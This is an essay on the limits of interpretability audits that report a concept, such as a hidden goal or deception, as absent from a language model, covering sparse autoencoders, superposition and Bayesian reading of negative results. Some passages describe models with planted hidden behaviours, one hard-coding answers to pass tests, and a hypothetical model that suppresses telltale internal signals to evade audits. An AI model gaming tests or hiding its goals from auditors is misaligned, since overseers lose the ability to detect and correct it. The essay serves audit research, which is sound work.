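# Validity of interpretability audits that report a concept as absent from a model

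## What it means to say that a model lacks a concept

An interpretability audit examines a neural network's internal computations, rather than its outputs, for properties that matter to the people who build, deploy or regulate it, such as a hidden goal or knowledge that the developers tried to erase. When auditors search for a concept and don't find it, they report it as absent. How useful that report is depends first on what "absent" means, because the word covers several claims that can be true or false independently.

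A concept here is any property for which the auditor can write a rule about what counts, such as a person's identity, an artistic style, or an intention to deceive. An instance is an input, or a position in an input, where the concept is present.

### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model passes text, cut into words and pieces of words called tokens, through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a list of numbers called the activation. A list of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, or equivalently an arrow from the origin to that point. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) note in *Toy Models of Superposition* that individual numbers in the list stand for single concepts in some image models, but that this seems rare in large language models, where one number often responds to several unrelated things.

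Most current work assumes instead that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, formalize this by writing the activation as the sum z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ, where aᵢ is the direction of concept i and zᵢ is how strongly the text expresses it.

A space of d dimensions can hold only d mutually perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. A network can use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. *Representational Capacity* (2026) cites the millions of features that researchers extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model whose activations have orders of magnitude fewer dimensions. These directions overlap slightly, so one concept's presence registers faintly as the presence of others,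 which is called interference. The added capacity outweighs the interference when concepts are sparse, meaning that any given text expresses only a few of them.

Elhage and colleagues argue that when a model represents three equally important and equally rare concepts in two dimensions, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with three arrows 120 degrees apart. For example, the concepts could be cats, violins and Arabic, each with an arrow of length one. A concept's reading is the projection of the activation onto its arrow. When a text concerns only cats, the cat reading is 1 and the other two are −½, the cosine of 120 degrees, so setting negative readings to zero gives the right answer. When cats and violins occur together, each of their readings is 1 − ½ = ½. When all three occur, the arrows cancel, so the activation and every reading are zero, just as they are for a text about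 none of the three.

Real models have far more dimensions, so the interference between any two concepts is small, but it adds up. If at most k concepts are active at once and each overlaps with a given readout by less than ε/k, the total error stays below ε. Building on this, Garg and colleagues prove that linear readouts (weighted sums of the activation's numbers) need a number of dimensions that grows roughly with k² to read every concept, whereas a non-linear decoder needs a number that grows only in proportion to k. A layer whose size falls between those two can store every concept as a direction, but linear readouts cannot recover them all accurately. Adding a bias and a simple non-linearity to the readout does not help much, and the most common search tool reads activations in that way.

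### Sparse autoencoders

That tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that learns a set of directions from a model's activations without anybody naming concepts beforehand. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper for a large public collection of SAEs that Google trained on its Gemma 3 models, give the standard form. An encoder turns the activation x into a long list of strengths, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

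f(x) = σ(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df(x) + c

Here W and D are matrices of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets every value below a threshold to zero. Each entry of f(x) is the strength of one latent, and the matching column of D is that latent's direction. The full set of latents is the dictionary, and it is much larger than the number of dimensions in x. Training minimises the loss

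‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The first term is the reconstruction error. In the second, ‖f(x)‖₀, known as L0, is the number of nonzero latents on this input, and λ is the penalty for each one. The dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2 range from about 16,000 latents to a million, with L0 targets between 10 and 150, so even the largest is trained to reconstruct each activation from a tiny fraction of its latents.

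McDougall and colleagues call the learned directions "latents" to distinguish them from "features", the concepts that the model is presumed to use. The two may not match, because the loss doesn't refer to concepts. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, stress that the objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, not the recovery of any particular structure. A person or another model labels each latent afterwards, based on the texts on which it fires. With a probe, the researcher instead starts with a named concept and labelled examples, and trains a classifier to predict the concept from activations.

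### Four readings of absence

With these tools in view, "the model lacks concept C" can mean at least four things.

| Reading | What it claims | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Not decodable | No decoder can recover C from the activations, at any layer | A decoder that detects C in new text, at any layer |
| Not at this layer | The activations at the layer examined do not represent C | A decoder that detects C at that same layer |
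| Not used | The model represents C, but C makes no difference to its later computation | An edit to C alone that changes the output as predicted |
| Not active here | C did not become active on the inputs tried | Activity of C on one of those inputs |

Suppose a model's training text contained a few pages about a minor cellist, and the model learned some facts about her but has never mentioned her. The concept being audited is her identity. To test the claim that this concept cannot be decoded from the model's activations, an auditor could collect passages that describe her without naming her, mix them with passages about other cellists, and train probes at every layer to tell the two apart. If every probe fails, the claim has some support, but only for decoders of the type tried. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) distinguishes concepts in superposition that a linear decoder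 can recover from those that require a non-linear one, and a linear probe will miss the latter.

The auditor may instead have searched only one early layer. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) used SAEs to study how Gemma 2 models handle familiar and unfamiliar names, and found that the latents that best separated known from unknown entities were in the middle layers. An auditor who searched only an early layer could therefore correctly find no sign of the concept there, but would be wrong to conclude that the model lacks it.

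A model's activations may also distinguish the right answer from wrong ones even when its output gives a wrong answer. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested three open models on about 1,700 factual questions and trained a linear classifier on the models' internal states to judge candidate answers. The classifier ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably than any score derived from the models' output probabilities, with an average relative gap of 40%. In 9% of the questions, it ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced that answer once in 1,000 attempts. The researchers had to supply the right answer as a candidate in these cases, so the result shows that the activations distinguish the right answer from wrong ones when it is in the input. It doesn't show that the model retrieves the answer unprompted and then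 fails to use it.

The last possibility is that none of the texts given to the model activated its concept of the cellist. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 reproduce 95–98% of them when shown the passage in which the fact originally appeared. When asked ordinary questions without room to reason first, the same models fail to recall 25–33%. Recall is worse for rare facts and for questions that reverse the order of the source. For example, a model may state where the band Oasis played its first gig but fail to say which band played its first gig at that club. These tests measure outputs, so they do not directly show what happened inside the models, but they make it hard to treat a model's failure to mention a person as evidence that it has no information about her.

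The model stores facts of this kind in its weights, which are its fixed parameters. Activations exist only while the model processes a particular input, so they contain no trace of the cellist until a text brings her up. A finding about activations therefore applies to the model only to the extent that the audit used suitable inputs.

Of these distinctions, the one between representing a concept and using it causes the most trouble. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, treat it as a basic step in reasoning about mechanisms and note that neuroscientists had to learn it first. Small experiments have found evidence of each without the other. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), probes could read nesting depth from two-layer networks that process brackets, but deleting the directions those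 probes used had almost no effect on the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) also reports the reverse. In image models that count objects, swapping certain middle-layer activations flipped the count even though probes recovered little count information from them.

*Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) presents the most awkward case for an auditor. It examines a model's estimate of how expert its conversation partner is. Probes decoded this estimate best at layer 8, but changing it there had no effect. The estimate began to influence the output near layer 36, and probes could decode little from the layers where it had this influence. An auditor who probed only those later layers could well have reported the concept absent even though it influenced the output there. The experiment covers one model and 28 base conversations, so it is still unclear how common this pattern is.

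Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that decoding a concept establishes only a correlation, and that showing the model uses the concept requires an intervention. Which reading an auditor needs depends on the audit's purpose. An auditor worried about leaked personal data should ask whether the information can be decoded, because an attacker may extract information that the model never acts on. An auditor worried about a hidden goal may care mainly about whether the model uses the concept.

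### Five steps to a detection

For an SAE search to find a concept, five things have to go right in sequence.

1. The inputs activate the concept. Elhage and colleagues observe that language models have information about people of modest fame, whose names presumably turn up in less than one token in a million. If a concept occurs at random once per million tokens, a sample of 500,000 tokens contains no instance about 61% of the time.
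2. The layer examined carries it. McDougall and colleagues warn that a model can spread one feature over several layers, in which case SAEs trained on each layer separately give an incomplete picture.
3. The dictionary has latents for it. A dictionary may be too small, or its training text may have contained too few instances.
4. Those latents fire. A more specialised latent sometimes takes over part of a broader one's work, which is why Lamsiyah and colleagues reject the inference from an inactive latent to absent information.
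5. The searcher recognises them. A latent that responds to deception, under the label "dialogue in crime fiction", will not turn up in a search for deception.

If any step in this sequence fails, the search returns an empty list, which doesn't show which step failed. Even if each of the five steps succeeds 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones did, the whole search succeeds only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). This is the search's sensitivity, the probability that it reports a concept that is present.

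The steps correspond only partly to the four readings. If the first step fails, "not active here" is true, and if the second fails, "not at this layer" is true. But if the third, fourth or fifth fails, all four readings can be false. The auditor can have nothing to report even though the concept is decodable, is in the layer examined, affects the output and was active on the inputs. No step corresponds to "not used", because a search for latents does not test whether the model uses the concept.

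### Missing some instances and missing the concept

An audit can succeed even if the SAE misses a concept on most of the inputs where it occurs. If a latent for deception fires on one deceptive passage in ten, a system that relies on it to flag every deceptive message is nearly useless, but an auditor who only has to say whether the model represents deception needs to recognise just one hit. If there are 50 deceptive passages and each independently has a 10% chance of detection, the chance of missing all of them is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

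The trouble is that misses are often not independent. When the dictionary has no latent for a concept, the search fails on every instance at once. Let q be the probability of such a wholesale failure, and r the chance of detecting any one instance otherwise. The probability of missing the concept after n instances is then

q + (1 − q)(1 − r)ⁿ

If q is 20% and r is 10%, the chance of a miss is 48% with ten instances and just over 20% with fifty. Adding more instances can't bring it below 20%. More test inputs help with the first and fourth steps, where failures can vary from one input to the next, but they do little to fix a gap in the dictionary or a wrong label.

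A latent that covers only part of a concept can also mislead an auditor. It may activate on deception in English but not in other languages, or on lies about facts but not lies about intentions. The auditor correctly reports that the concept is present, then sees no activation in a new setting and reports that the model is not being deceptive there. The second report is also a claim of absence, and correctly finding the concept earlier is not evidence for it.

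### The hope of listing every feature

Interpretability researchers once hoped to list all of a model's features, a more ambitious plan than searching for one concept at a time. Elhage and colleagues saw this as the most promising way to become confident that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate. With a complete list, researchers could say that no feature does a particular thing, and they could also find dangers that nobody had thought to look for. Elhage and colleagues called any method that produces such a list a "solution to superposition".

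They also saw that a list of features would not be enough. A model that represents the world well has to represent deception, for example to follow a novel or spot a scam, so "there is no deception feature" is probably false of any capable model and is not quite the assurance anyone wants. They suggested claiming instead that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits, the chains of computation that lead to particular behaviour. This amounts to the "not used" reading applied to every feature of the relevant kind, and showing it requires a map of the circuits as well as the list.

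An auditor testing for one named concept can use a written rule, known instances, and models into which researchers have deliberately trained the concept. None of these exists for a feature that nobody has named, and an auditor who tries to list all of a model's features has no clear way to tell when the list is complete. Superposition prevents the auditor from finding and removing directions one at a time until the dimensions run out, because removing one direction damages others. Larger dictionaries do not provide a stopping point either. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that in the limit an SAE assigns one latent to each data point. They add that the field has no satisfactory definition of a feature, and that the strong version of the linear hypothesis, on which every concept is a direction, is false for some models. Hu and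 colleagues report that SAEs trained independently on the same activations can settle on different individual features, so two auditors could each produce a full dictionary and end up with different features.

Small error rates also add up when an audit covers many concepts. Suppose a model contains 500 harmful concepts and the auditor has only a 1% chance of missing each one, independently of the rest. The auditor will miss at least one more than 99% of the time.

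## What a negative result is worth

A patient who tests negative may still be ill. How likely that is depends on how often the test misses the illness and how likely the illness was before the test. Most of this calculation also applies when an auditor searches a model for a concept and finds nothing.

### From detection rates to a probability

In any given model, a concept is either present or absent under the auditor's definition of "present", and the audit either reports it or doesn't.

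| | Concept present | Concept absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Audit reports it** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Audit reports nothing** | Miss | Correct negative |

*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) sets out the standard measures. Sensitivity (Se) is hits divided by hits plus misses. Specificity (Sp) is the probability of a negative result when the condition is absent, or correct negatives divided by correct negatives plus false alarms. Both are conditional on whether the concept is present, which the auditor doesn't know. The negative predictive value is the probability that the concept is absent, given that the audit found nothing.

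Suppose the concept is present in 100 of 1,000 cases, and the audit has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.95. It detects the concept in 70 of the 100 cases and misses it in 30. In the other 900, it wrongly reports the concept as present in 45 and correctly reports it as absent in 855. The audit therefore reports the concept as absent in 885 cases and is wrong in 30 of them, or 3.4%, so its negative predictive value is 96.6%.

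More generally, let π be the prior, the probability that the concept is present before the audit. An audit can find nothing in two ways. Either the concept is present and the audit misses it, with probability π(1 − Se), or the concept is absent and the audit raises no false alarm, with probability (1 − π)Sp. Therefore

P(present | nothing found) = π(1 − Se) / [π(1 − Se) + (1 − π)Sp]

With specificity fixed at 0.95, the formula gives these probabilities that the concept is present after all:

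| Sensitivity | Prior of 10% | Prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 7.6% | 42% |
| 0.70 | 3.4% | 24% |
| 0.90 | 1.2% | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Using odds makes it easier to separate the audit's effect from the prior's. The negative likelihood ratio, (1 − Se)/Sp, is the probability that the audit finds nothing when the concept is present, divided by the probability that it finds nothing when the concept is absent. Multiplying the prior odds that the concept is present by this ratio gives the odds after a negative result. With a sensitivity of 0.7, the ratio is 0.32, so a negative result cuts the odds to about a third of their prior value. With a sensitivity of 0.3, the ratio is 0.74, so the odds fall by only about a quarter.

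Predictive value alone can make a worthless audit look good. If the prior probability that the concept is present is 10%, an auditor who writes "nothing found" every time, without looking at the model, is right 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio of that procedure is 1, so its negative results are no evidence that the concept is absent.

Specificity matters much less for a negative result. If it falls from 0.95 to 0.80 in the example above, the remaining probability rises only from 3.4% to 4.0%. An auditor who mainly fears misses might therefore lower the threshold for reporting a concept. If this raises sensitivity to 0.9 and lowers specificity to 0.6, the remaining probability falls to 1.8%, but the auditor must investigate 360 false alarms among the 900 cases where the concept is absent.

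### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

A common reply to a negative finding is that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Altman and Bland (1995) used the saying as the title of a paper warning readers of medical research not to misinterpret a "not significant" result, for example as showing that a treatment has no effect. The warning is a good one for small trials. A trial's power is the probability that it detects a real effect, which is equivalent to an audit's sensitivity. A trial with 30% power and a 5% false-positive rate has the same likelihood ratio as the weaker audit above, so a negative result lowers the chance that the treatment works only from 10% to 7.6%.

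As a general principle, though, the saying is false. For any prior strictly between 0 and 1, finding nothing makes the concept less probable whenever (1 − Se)/Sp is below 1, which is the same as

Se + Sp > 1

A negative result is evidence that a concept is absent only if the audit reports the concept more often when it is present than when it is absent. Any audit whose positive results are evidence of presence meets this condition, so an auditor who accepts a positive result as evidence can't consistently dismiss a negative one as no evidence at all. A negative result is no evidence only when sensitivity plus specificity (Se + Sp) equals 1, because the result is then equally likely whether or not the concept is present.

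If an audit's sensitivity and specificity sum to less than 1, finding nothing is evidence that the concept is *present*. This could happen if training had taught models with a hidden goal to suppress a telltale latent during audits, while the latent still fired occasionally in models without the goal. If the audit flags 5% of models with the goal and 10% of models without it, a negative result raises the probability that a model has the goal from 10% to 10.5%.

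The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence survives because the evidence is often very weak. Consider a search with a sensitivity of 0.02 and a specificity of 0.999. A hit would raise a 10% prior to 69%, but finding nothing would lower it only to 9.8%. Elliott Sober, in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009), analyses the problem in these Bayesian terms and suggests that people round such small differences down to zero. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, reach a similar conclusion about the fallacy of inferring that a claim is false because nobody has shown it to be true. They hold that some such arguments are legitimate, and that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound.

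Archaeologists regularly infer that something was absent because they found no trace of it. Wallach, in *Inference from absence*, finds that they often give a missing trace the same weight as a physical find. This is reasonable when the thing would very likely have left traces that a search would find. A settlement leaves many durable objects that are easy to tell apart from the soil, so a thorough dig that finds none is strong evidence that nobody lived there. Similarly, an audit that doesn't find a concept is strong evidence of its absence when the audit has high sensitivity, meaning it would very likely detect the concept if the model had it.

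Matthew Brewer defends a more permissive view with an example from geology. Some rocks that are thought to form only where one tectonic plate slides beneath another are missing from the record before about a billion years ago. Some geologists infer that plate tectonics had not yet begun, although it's doubtful that anyone should expect traces of such ancient events to survive. Brewer thinks they are right to treat the absence as evidence, because doing so gives researchers definite assumptions to test, such as whether erosion would have destroyed the rocks. An auditor could likewise adopt "the model lacks this concept" as a working hypothesis and then test whether the inputs and the dictionary could have revealed the concept. This is a sensible way to plan research, but someone deciding whether to deploy the model needs to know how probable the hypothesis is, and that probability changes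 only with the test results, not because an auditor has provisionally adopted the hypothesis.

### Sensitivity as a product of five steps

The sensitivity of a search with a sparse autoencoder is the product of the probabilities of its five steps:

Se = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

Each factor is the probability that one step succeeds, given that the model has the concept and the earlier steps succeeded. If every factor is 0.9, the sensitivity is 0.59. After a negative result, the probability that the concept is present is then 4.6% if the prior was 10%, and 30% if the prior was 50%.

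The formula can also be solved for the sensitivity an audit needs. With specificity at 0.95, lowering a 10% prior to 1% requires a sensitivity of about 0.91, which means about 0.98 at every step. Lowering a 50% prior to 1% requires about 0.99 overall and 0.998 at every step.

If one step is unlikely to succeed, so is the whole search, however good the other steps are, because a product of probabilities can't be larger than its smallest factor. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent investigate language models in which they had planted hidden behaviours. One model wrote code that passed impossible programming tests by hard-coding the expected answers. The SAE surfaced relevant latents, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but agents given this evidence kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code and failed to identify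 the behaviour.

Because the factors are conditional, an auditor can't measure the five rates separately and multiply them. Rare concepts are likely to fail at several steps at once, since few inputs activate them and the dictionary had few examples to learn from. Suppose half of all concepts are common and always pass both of these steps, while the other half are rare and pass each with probability 0.6, independently. Each step then has an 80% pass rate over all concepts, and multiplying the two rates gives 64%. The true rate of passing both steps is 68% over all concepts but only 36% for rare ones, and a hidden goal may well be rare.

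### The prior for a single model

A doctor can often estimate the prior by counting how many similar patients turned out to have the disease. An auditor usually has one model and no survey of how many comparable models conceal the same goal, so the auditor has to judge the prior from things like how developers trained the model and what earlier versions did. Two auditors who agree about everything that happened in an audit with a sensitivity of 0.7 can still put the remaining risk at 3.4% and 24% if their priors were 10% and 50%. An audit report is therefore more useful if it states the likelihood ratio, which readers can combine with their own priors.

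If the prior probability that a model represents a concept is high enough, a negative result is more likely to mean that the search failed than that the concept is absent. A capable language model almost certainly represents deception, for the reasons Elhage and colleagues give. With a prior of 95%, if a search with a sensitivity of 0.7 finds no latent for deception, there is still an 86% chance that the model represents it.

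*An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* points out a related difficulty, which is that the usual definition of sensitivity doesn't specify a population. If an auditor runs the same SAE on the same inputs and model, the search gives the same answer every time. A sensitivity of 0.7 then means that the search would succeed in 70% of comparable cases, and someone has to decide which cases are comparable. Repeated runs by an AI agent do vary, but they measure only the detection rate for the model tested. Using SAEs, Sheshadri and colleagues' agent identified one model's planted bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, which is little evidence of how often it would succeed on other models.

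### Obvious cases and subtle ones

Researchers usually measure sensitivity on cases where they are confident the concept is present, and those tend to be the obvious ones. Test performance varies with the cases chosen, which doctors call the spectrum effect. As Usher-Smith and colleagues explain, most diseases come in degrees and every test has some error, so a test mostly misclassifies people near the cut-off. A pregnancy test will look better at an antenatal clinic than in the wider community, where some women are in the first days of pregnancy.

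Their worked example is a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. In a study that compares hospital patients known to be infected with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, the test's sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. In the general population they are 72% and 92%. If 10% of patients have the infection, the chance that a patient with a negative result is infected is 0.3% using the first pair of figures and 3.3% using the second, about ten times as high.

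The same thing can happen with a latent that fires when a concept's strength passes a threshold of 1. Suppose the measured strength varies around its average with a standard deviation of 0.5. If blatant lies have an average strength of 2 and subtle ones average 1.1, the latent fires on 98% of the blatant lies but only 58% of the subtle ones. An auditor who validates the latent on blatant lies and then searches for subtle ones will greatly overrate a negative result.

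In AuditBench, which tests whole audits, the agent identified the planted behaviour in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, averaged across tools. Every model in the set has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure specificity. If we assume a specificity of 0.95, a negative result lowers a 10% prior to 5.4% using the first rate and 8.3% using the second. Nobody knows which group better resembles a future model with a goal of its own. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that a benchmark built around one way of training the models could create false confidence.

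Models that pass one audit are, on average, harder to catch with the next. Suppose 100 models have a hidden goal, of which 50 are easy to catch (sensitivity 0.9) and 50 are hard (0.1). The first audit catches 50 models. Of the 50 it misses, 45 are hard, so a second audit of the same kind would catch only 18% of those 50. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a similar danger as systems grow. If detection gets worse with scale, which is plausible for behaviour that selection has favoured because it evades audits, alignment as measured by audits can stay flat while true alignment falls towards zero.

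### Cases that nobody checked

Another bias, called verification bias, arises when researchers check the truth mainly in cases where the test was positive. In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) give the example of 500 patients who have a scan for cancer. The scan is abnormal in 100, of whom 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of the 55 cancers, an apparent sensitivity of 91%.

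But most of the patients with normal scans never had a biopsy. If cancer was as common in patients without biopsies as in those with the same scan result who had one, there are about 67 cancers among the 100 abnormal scans (two thirds) and 50 among the 400 normal ones (one eighth). The corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%. This figure depends heavily on the five cancers found in the 40 biopsies of patients with normal scans. If those biopsies had found two cancers, it would be 77%, and if they had found one, it would be 87%.

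Interpretability researchers run into this bias when they interpret a latent by reading the texts that activate it. Those texts are all positives, so reading them can't show what the latent misses. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts similar to each latent's activating examples and counted how many of them activated it. Of 1,347 latents that scored highly on interpretability, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human judges, who didn't know where each text came from, rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its activating examples. They gave the same rating to 83% of genuine activating examples, so poor imitations don't explain the failures.

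Most of the latents did well, but the test is lenient for an auditor's purposes. It measures whether a latent fires on texts like those that already activate it. A latent that responds only to lies about money could get a perfect score and still miss every other kind of lie. Tian and colleagues also excluded latents with fewer than 15 activating examples in two million tokens, which removed many of the rare concepts an audit might look for.

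An auditor who finds some failures and knows the detection rate can estimate the total number. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* divides the number of failures found by the probability of detecting each one, so four failures found at a detection rate of 20% suggest about twenty in all. This correction doesn't help an auditor who finds none, because zero divided by any detection rate is zero.

### Cases with no agreed answer

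These calculations all assume that somebody can eventually find out whether the concept was present. Medicine has biopsies, which are imperfect but usually better than the test under study. Many of the concepts that matter most in AI audits have no comparable reference standard.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) makes this argument about strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. In one scenario from an existing honesty benchmark, a model plays a secret service agent, and the President asks about a possible breach at the facility the agent guards. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that everything was secure, which contradicted the facts in its instructions, so the benchmark would label the answer dishonest. But the model also described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice,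 as a novelist would. Smith and colleagues doubt that it believed the situation was real. If a deception detector doesn't flag this answer, it's unclear whether to count that as a miss or a correct negative.

Researchers can avoid some of these ambiguities by labelling an answer as deceptive only when the model's written reasoning states an intention to deceive. Smith and colleagues object that this labels all unspoken deception as benign. Suppose that 100 answers are deceptive, 60 with a stated intention and 40 without, and that a detector catches 54 of the first group and 4 of the second. Its sensitivity is 90% according to the labels, but its true sensitivity is 58%. The four unspoken deceptions it caught also count as false alarms.

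Artificial data avoids this problem because researchers who generate the activations know exactly which features are present. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) does this with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. It matches each SAE latent to the true feature it fits best, measures how reliably the latent fires when that feature is present, and averages the results over all latents. This average can still mislead an auditor who wants to know whether a feature is absent. It excludes features that no latent matches, so an SAE could score well while missing many features completely.

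## Concepts that the feature dictionary leaves out

A model can represent a concept for which the auditor's dictionary has no latent, and testing more inputs with that dictionary won't reveal it. The online commentary *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* distinguishes the probability that a concept is present when its latent fires from the probability that the dictionary has a latent for an important concept. A dictionary can lack latents for many important concepts even if the latents it does have fire only when their concepts are present.

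Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, is an early example. When asked, it could list all 32 London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) recounts that researchers trained a dictionary of 34 million latents on the model's activations and found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, leaving about 13 without a known latent. An auditor who relied on this dictionary might have reported a borough as absent from the model, even though the model could list it.

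### Rare concepts and a limited number of latents

The loss function explains why training favours common concepts. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, analyses a widely used version of the loss, which charges for the total strength of the active latents rather than their number:

‖x − x̂‖² + 2λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

Every strength fᵢ is zero or positive, and every latent's direction has length 1. Suppose a concept occurs at a fraction p of token positions, and each time it adds a vector of length a to the activation, at right angles to everything the dictionary already covers. Without a latent for the concept, the reconstruction lacks that vector, which costs a² per occurrence. With a latent of strength f, the cost is (a − f)² + 2λf. This is lowest at f = a − λ, where it equals 2λa − λ². The latent therefore saves (a − λ)² per occurrence, and its average saving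 over all the text is

p(a − λ)²

as long as a is greater than λ. If a is less than or equal to λ, the cheapest strength is zero and the latent is useless, even for a common concept. If a is greater than λ, the latent always lowers the loss a little, so the penalty alone does not exclude a rare concept. But the dictionary has a fixed number of latents, and a rare concept loses the competition for them because its saving is proportional to its frequency.

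For example, let λ be 1. Representing a concept of strength 10 that occurs once in a million tokens reduces the average loss by 0.000081. Representing a concept of strength 2 that occurs once in a thousand tokens reduces it by 0.001, about 12 times as much. Even an equally common concept of strength 1.3, barely above the penalty, gives a slightly larger reduction than the rare one. The loss given earlier, which adds λ for each active latent, gives a reduction of p(a² − λ) and leads to the same conclusion.

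Larger dictionaries reach further down the list. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that every activation is a sum of a few features from one fixed list, and rank those features by how often they occur. Let T(m) be the combined frequency of all the features ranked below the m-th. They prove that a dictionary of m latents with close to the lowest possible loss recovers feature i whenever

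pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that does not depend on m. The theorem also requires suitable sparsity and training text in which no two features always occur together. If frequency falls with the square of rank, the number of features that the theorem guarantees grows with the square root of m, so a dictionary has to be four times as large to double it. The bound is pessimistic, since simulated dictionaries recovered many more features than it guarantees.

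Peng and colleagues are optimistic about larger dictionaries. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a close match in every larger dictionary. On three sets of nested concepts (word prefixes, places and biological species), average recovery was best at the two largest sizes.

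Recovery of the concept "begins with a", however, fell as the dictionaries grew and then rose again at the largest sizes. An auditor with a medium-sized dictionary could therefore miss a concept that both a smaller and a larger one would reveal. The dip disappeared when the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use as many active latents as the largest ones.

The theorem guarantees recovery only for a concept whose frequency exceeds a multiple of the combined frequency of all concepts ranked too low to be included in the dictionary. A goal that becomes active in one text in ten million is unlikely to meet that condition, so the theorem is less reassuring for an auditor looking for something rare.

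### Concepts missing from the training text

In these formulas, p is how often the concept occurs in the text used to train the dictionary, which can differ greatly from how often it occurs in the audit. If the concept never occurs in the training text, p and the saving are both zero, regardless of the concept's strength or the dictionary's size. O'Neill and colleagues cite a case in which dictionaries trained on general pretraining text had no features for a chat model's refusals, while dictionaries trained on chat data did. A hidden goal that activates only after a particular phrase raises the same problem, and the auditor would have to guess the phrase to include it in the training text.

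Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on different collections of text to measure how much the choice of text matters. Between 26% and 59% of the directions in one dictionary had a close match in another, leaving 41–74% without one. Principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variance, mostly gave no matches and never more than 15%, so the dictionaries do share a real core.

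Dorrell offers a way to check whether a dictionary suits the audit's inputs. In an optimal dictionary, no latent fires only when another latent is also active. Dorrell tested this on an SAE trained on activations of GPT-2 small, using English web text. None of 14 million pairs of latents broke the rule on similar text, and none did on English Wikipedia. Some pairs did break it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. In code, one latent that responds to islands and beaches in web text fired on nested indentation, and only where a broader latent for spacing was also active.

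An auditor can run this check before searching for any concept, and many violations suggest that the dictionary doesn't fit the inputs. Finding no violations is weaker evidence, because a dictionary can satisfy the rule for every pair of latents it has and still lack a latent for the concept in question.

### Shapes that a latent cannot isolate

More latents and better text won't help if the SAE's design can't isolate the concept. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each design assumes something about how concepts are arranged in activation space. In the most common designs, ReLU and JumpReLU, a latent fires when a weighted sum of the activation's values passes a threshold, so it responds to everything on one side of a flat boundary.

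Suppose activations lie along a line, with ordinary text at 0, concept A at 1 and concept B at 3. A latent that fires above 2 isolates B. One that fires above 0.5 responds to both A and B, and one that fires below 2 responds to both A and ordinary text. No latent with a single threshold isolates A, even though A has a distinct value on the line.

The researchers tested this on two-dimensional clusters of artificial data, some far from the origin and some close. They scored latents by F1, which is 1 when a latent fires on every instance of a concept and on nothing else. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 for a concept that a flat boundary could separate from the rest, but never above 0.5 for a concept that it could not. A new design, SpaDE, whose latents respond to distance from learned points, scored 1 on both kinds of concept.

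Another popular design, TopK, keeps the k strongest latents on every input, so it uses the same number for simple and complicated concepts. *Projecting Assumptions* tested it on five artificial concepts with 6 to 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a concept's variance only when k exceeded the concept's number of dimensions. Real models also have concepts with more than one dimension, such as the days of the week, which can lie around a circle in a plane. According to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), an SAE captures such a shape through a group of latents whose directions together span it. An auditor who expects one latent for the day of the week may not recognise the several latents that each capture part of it.

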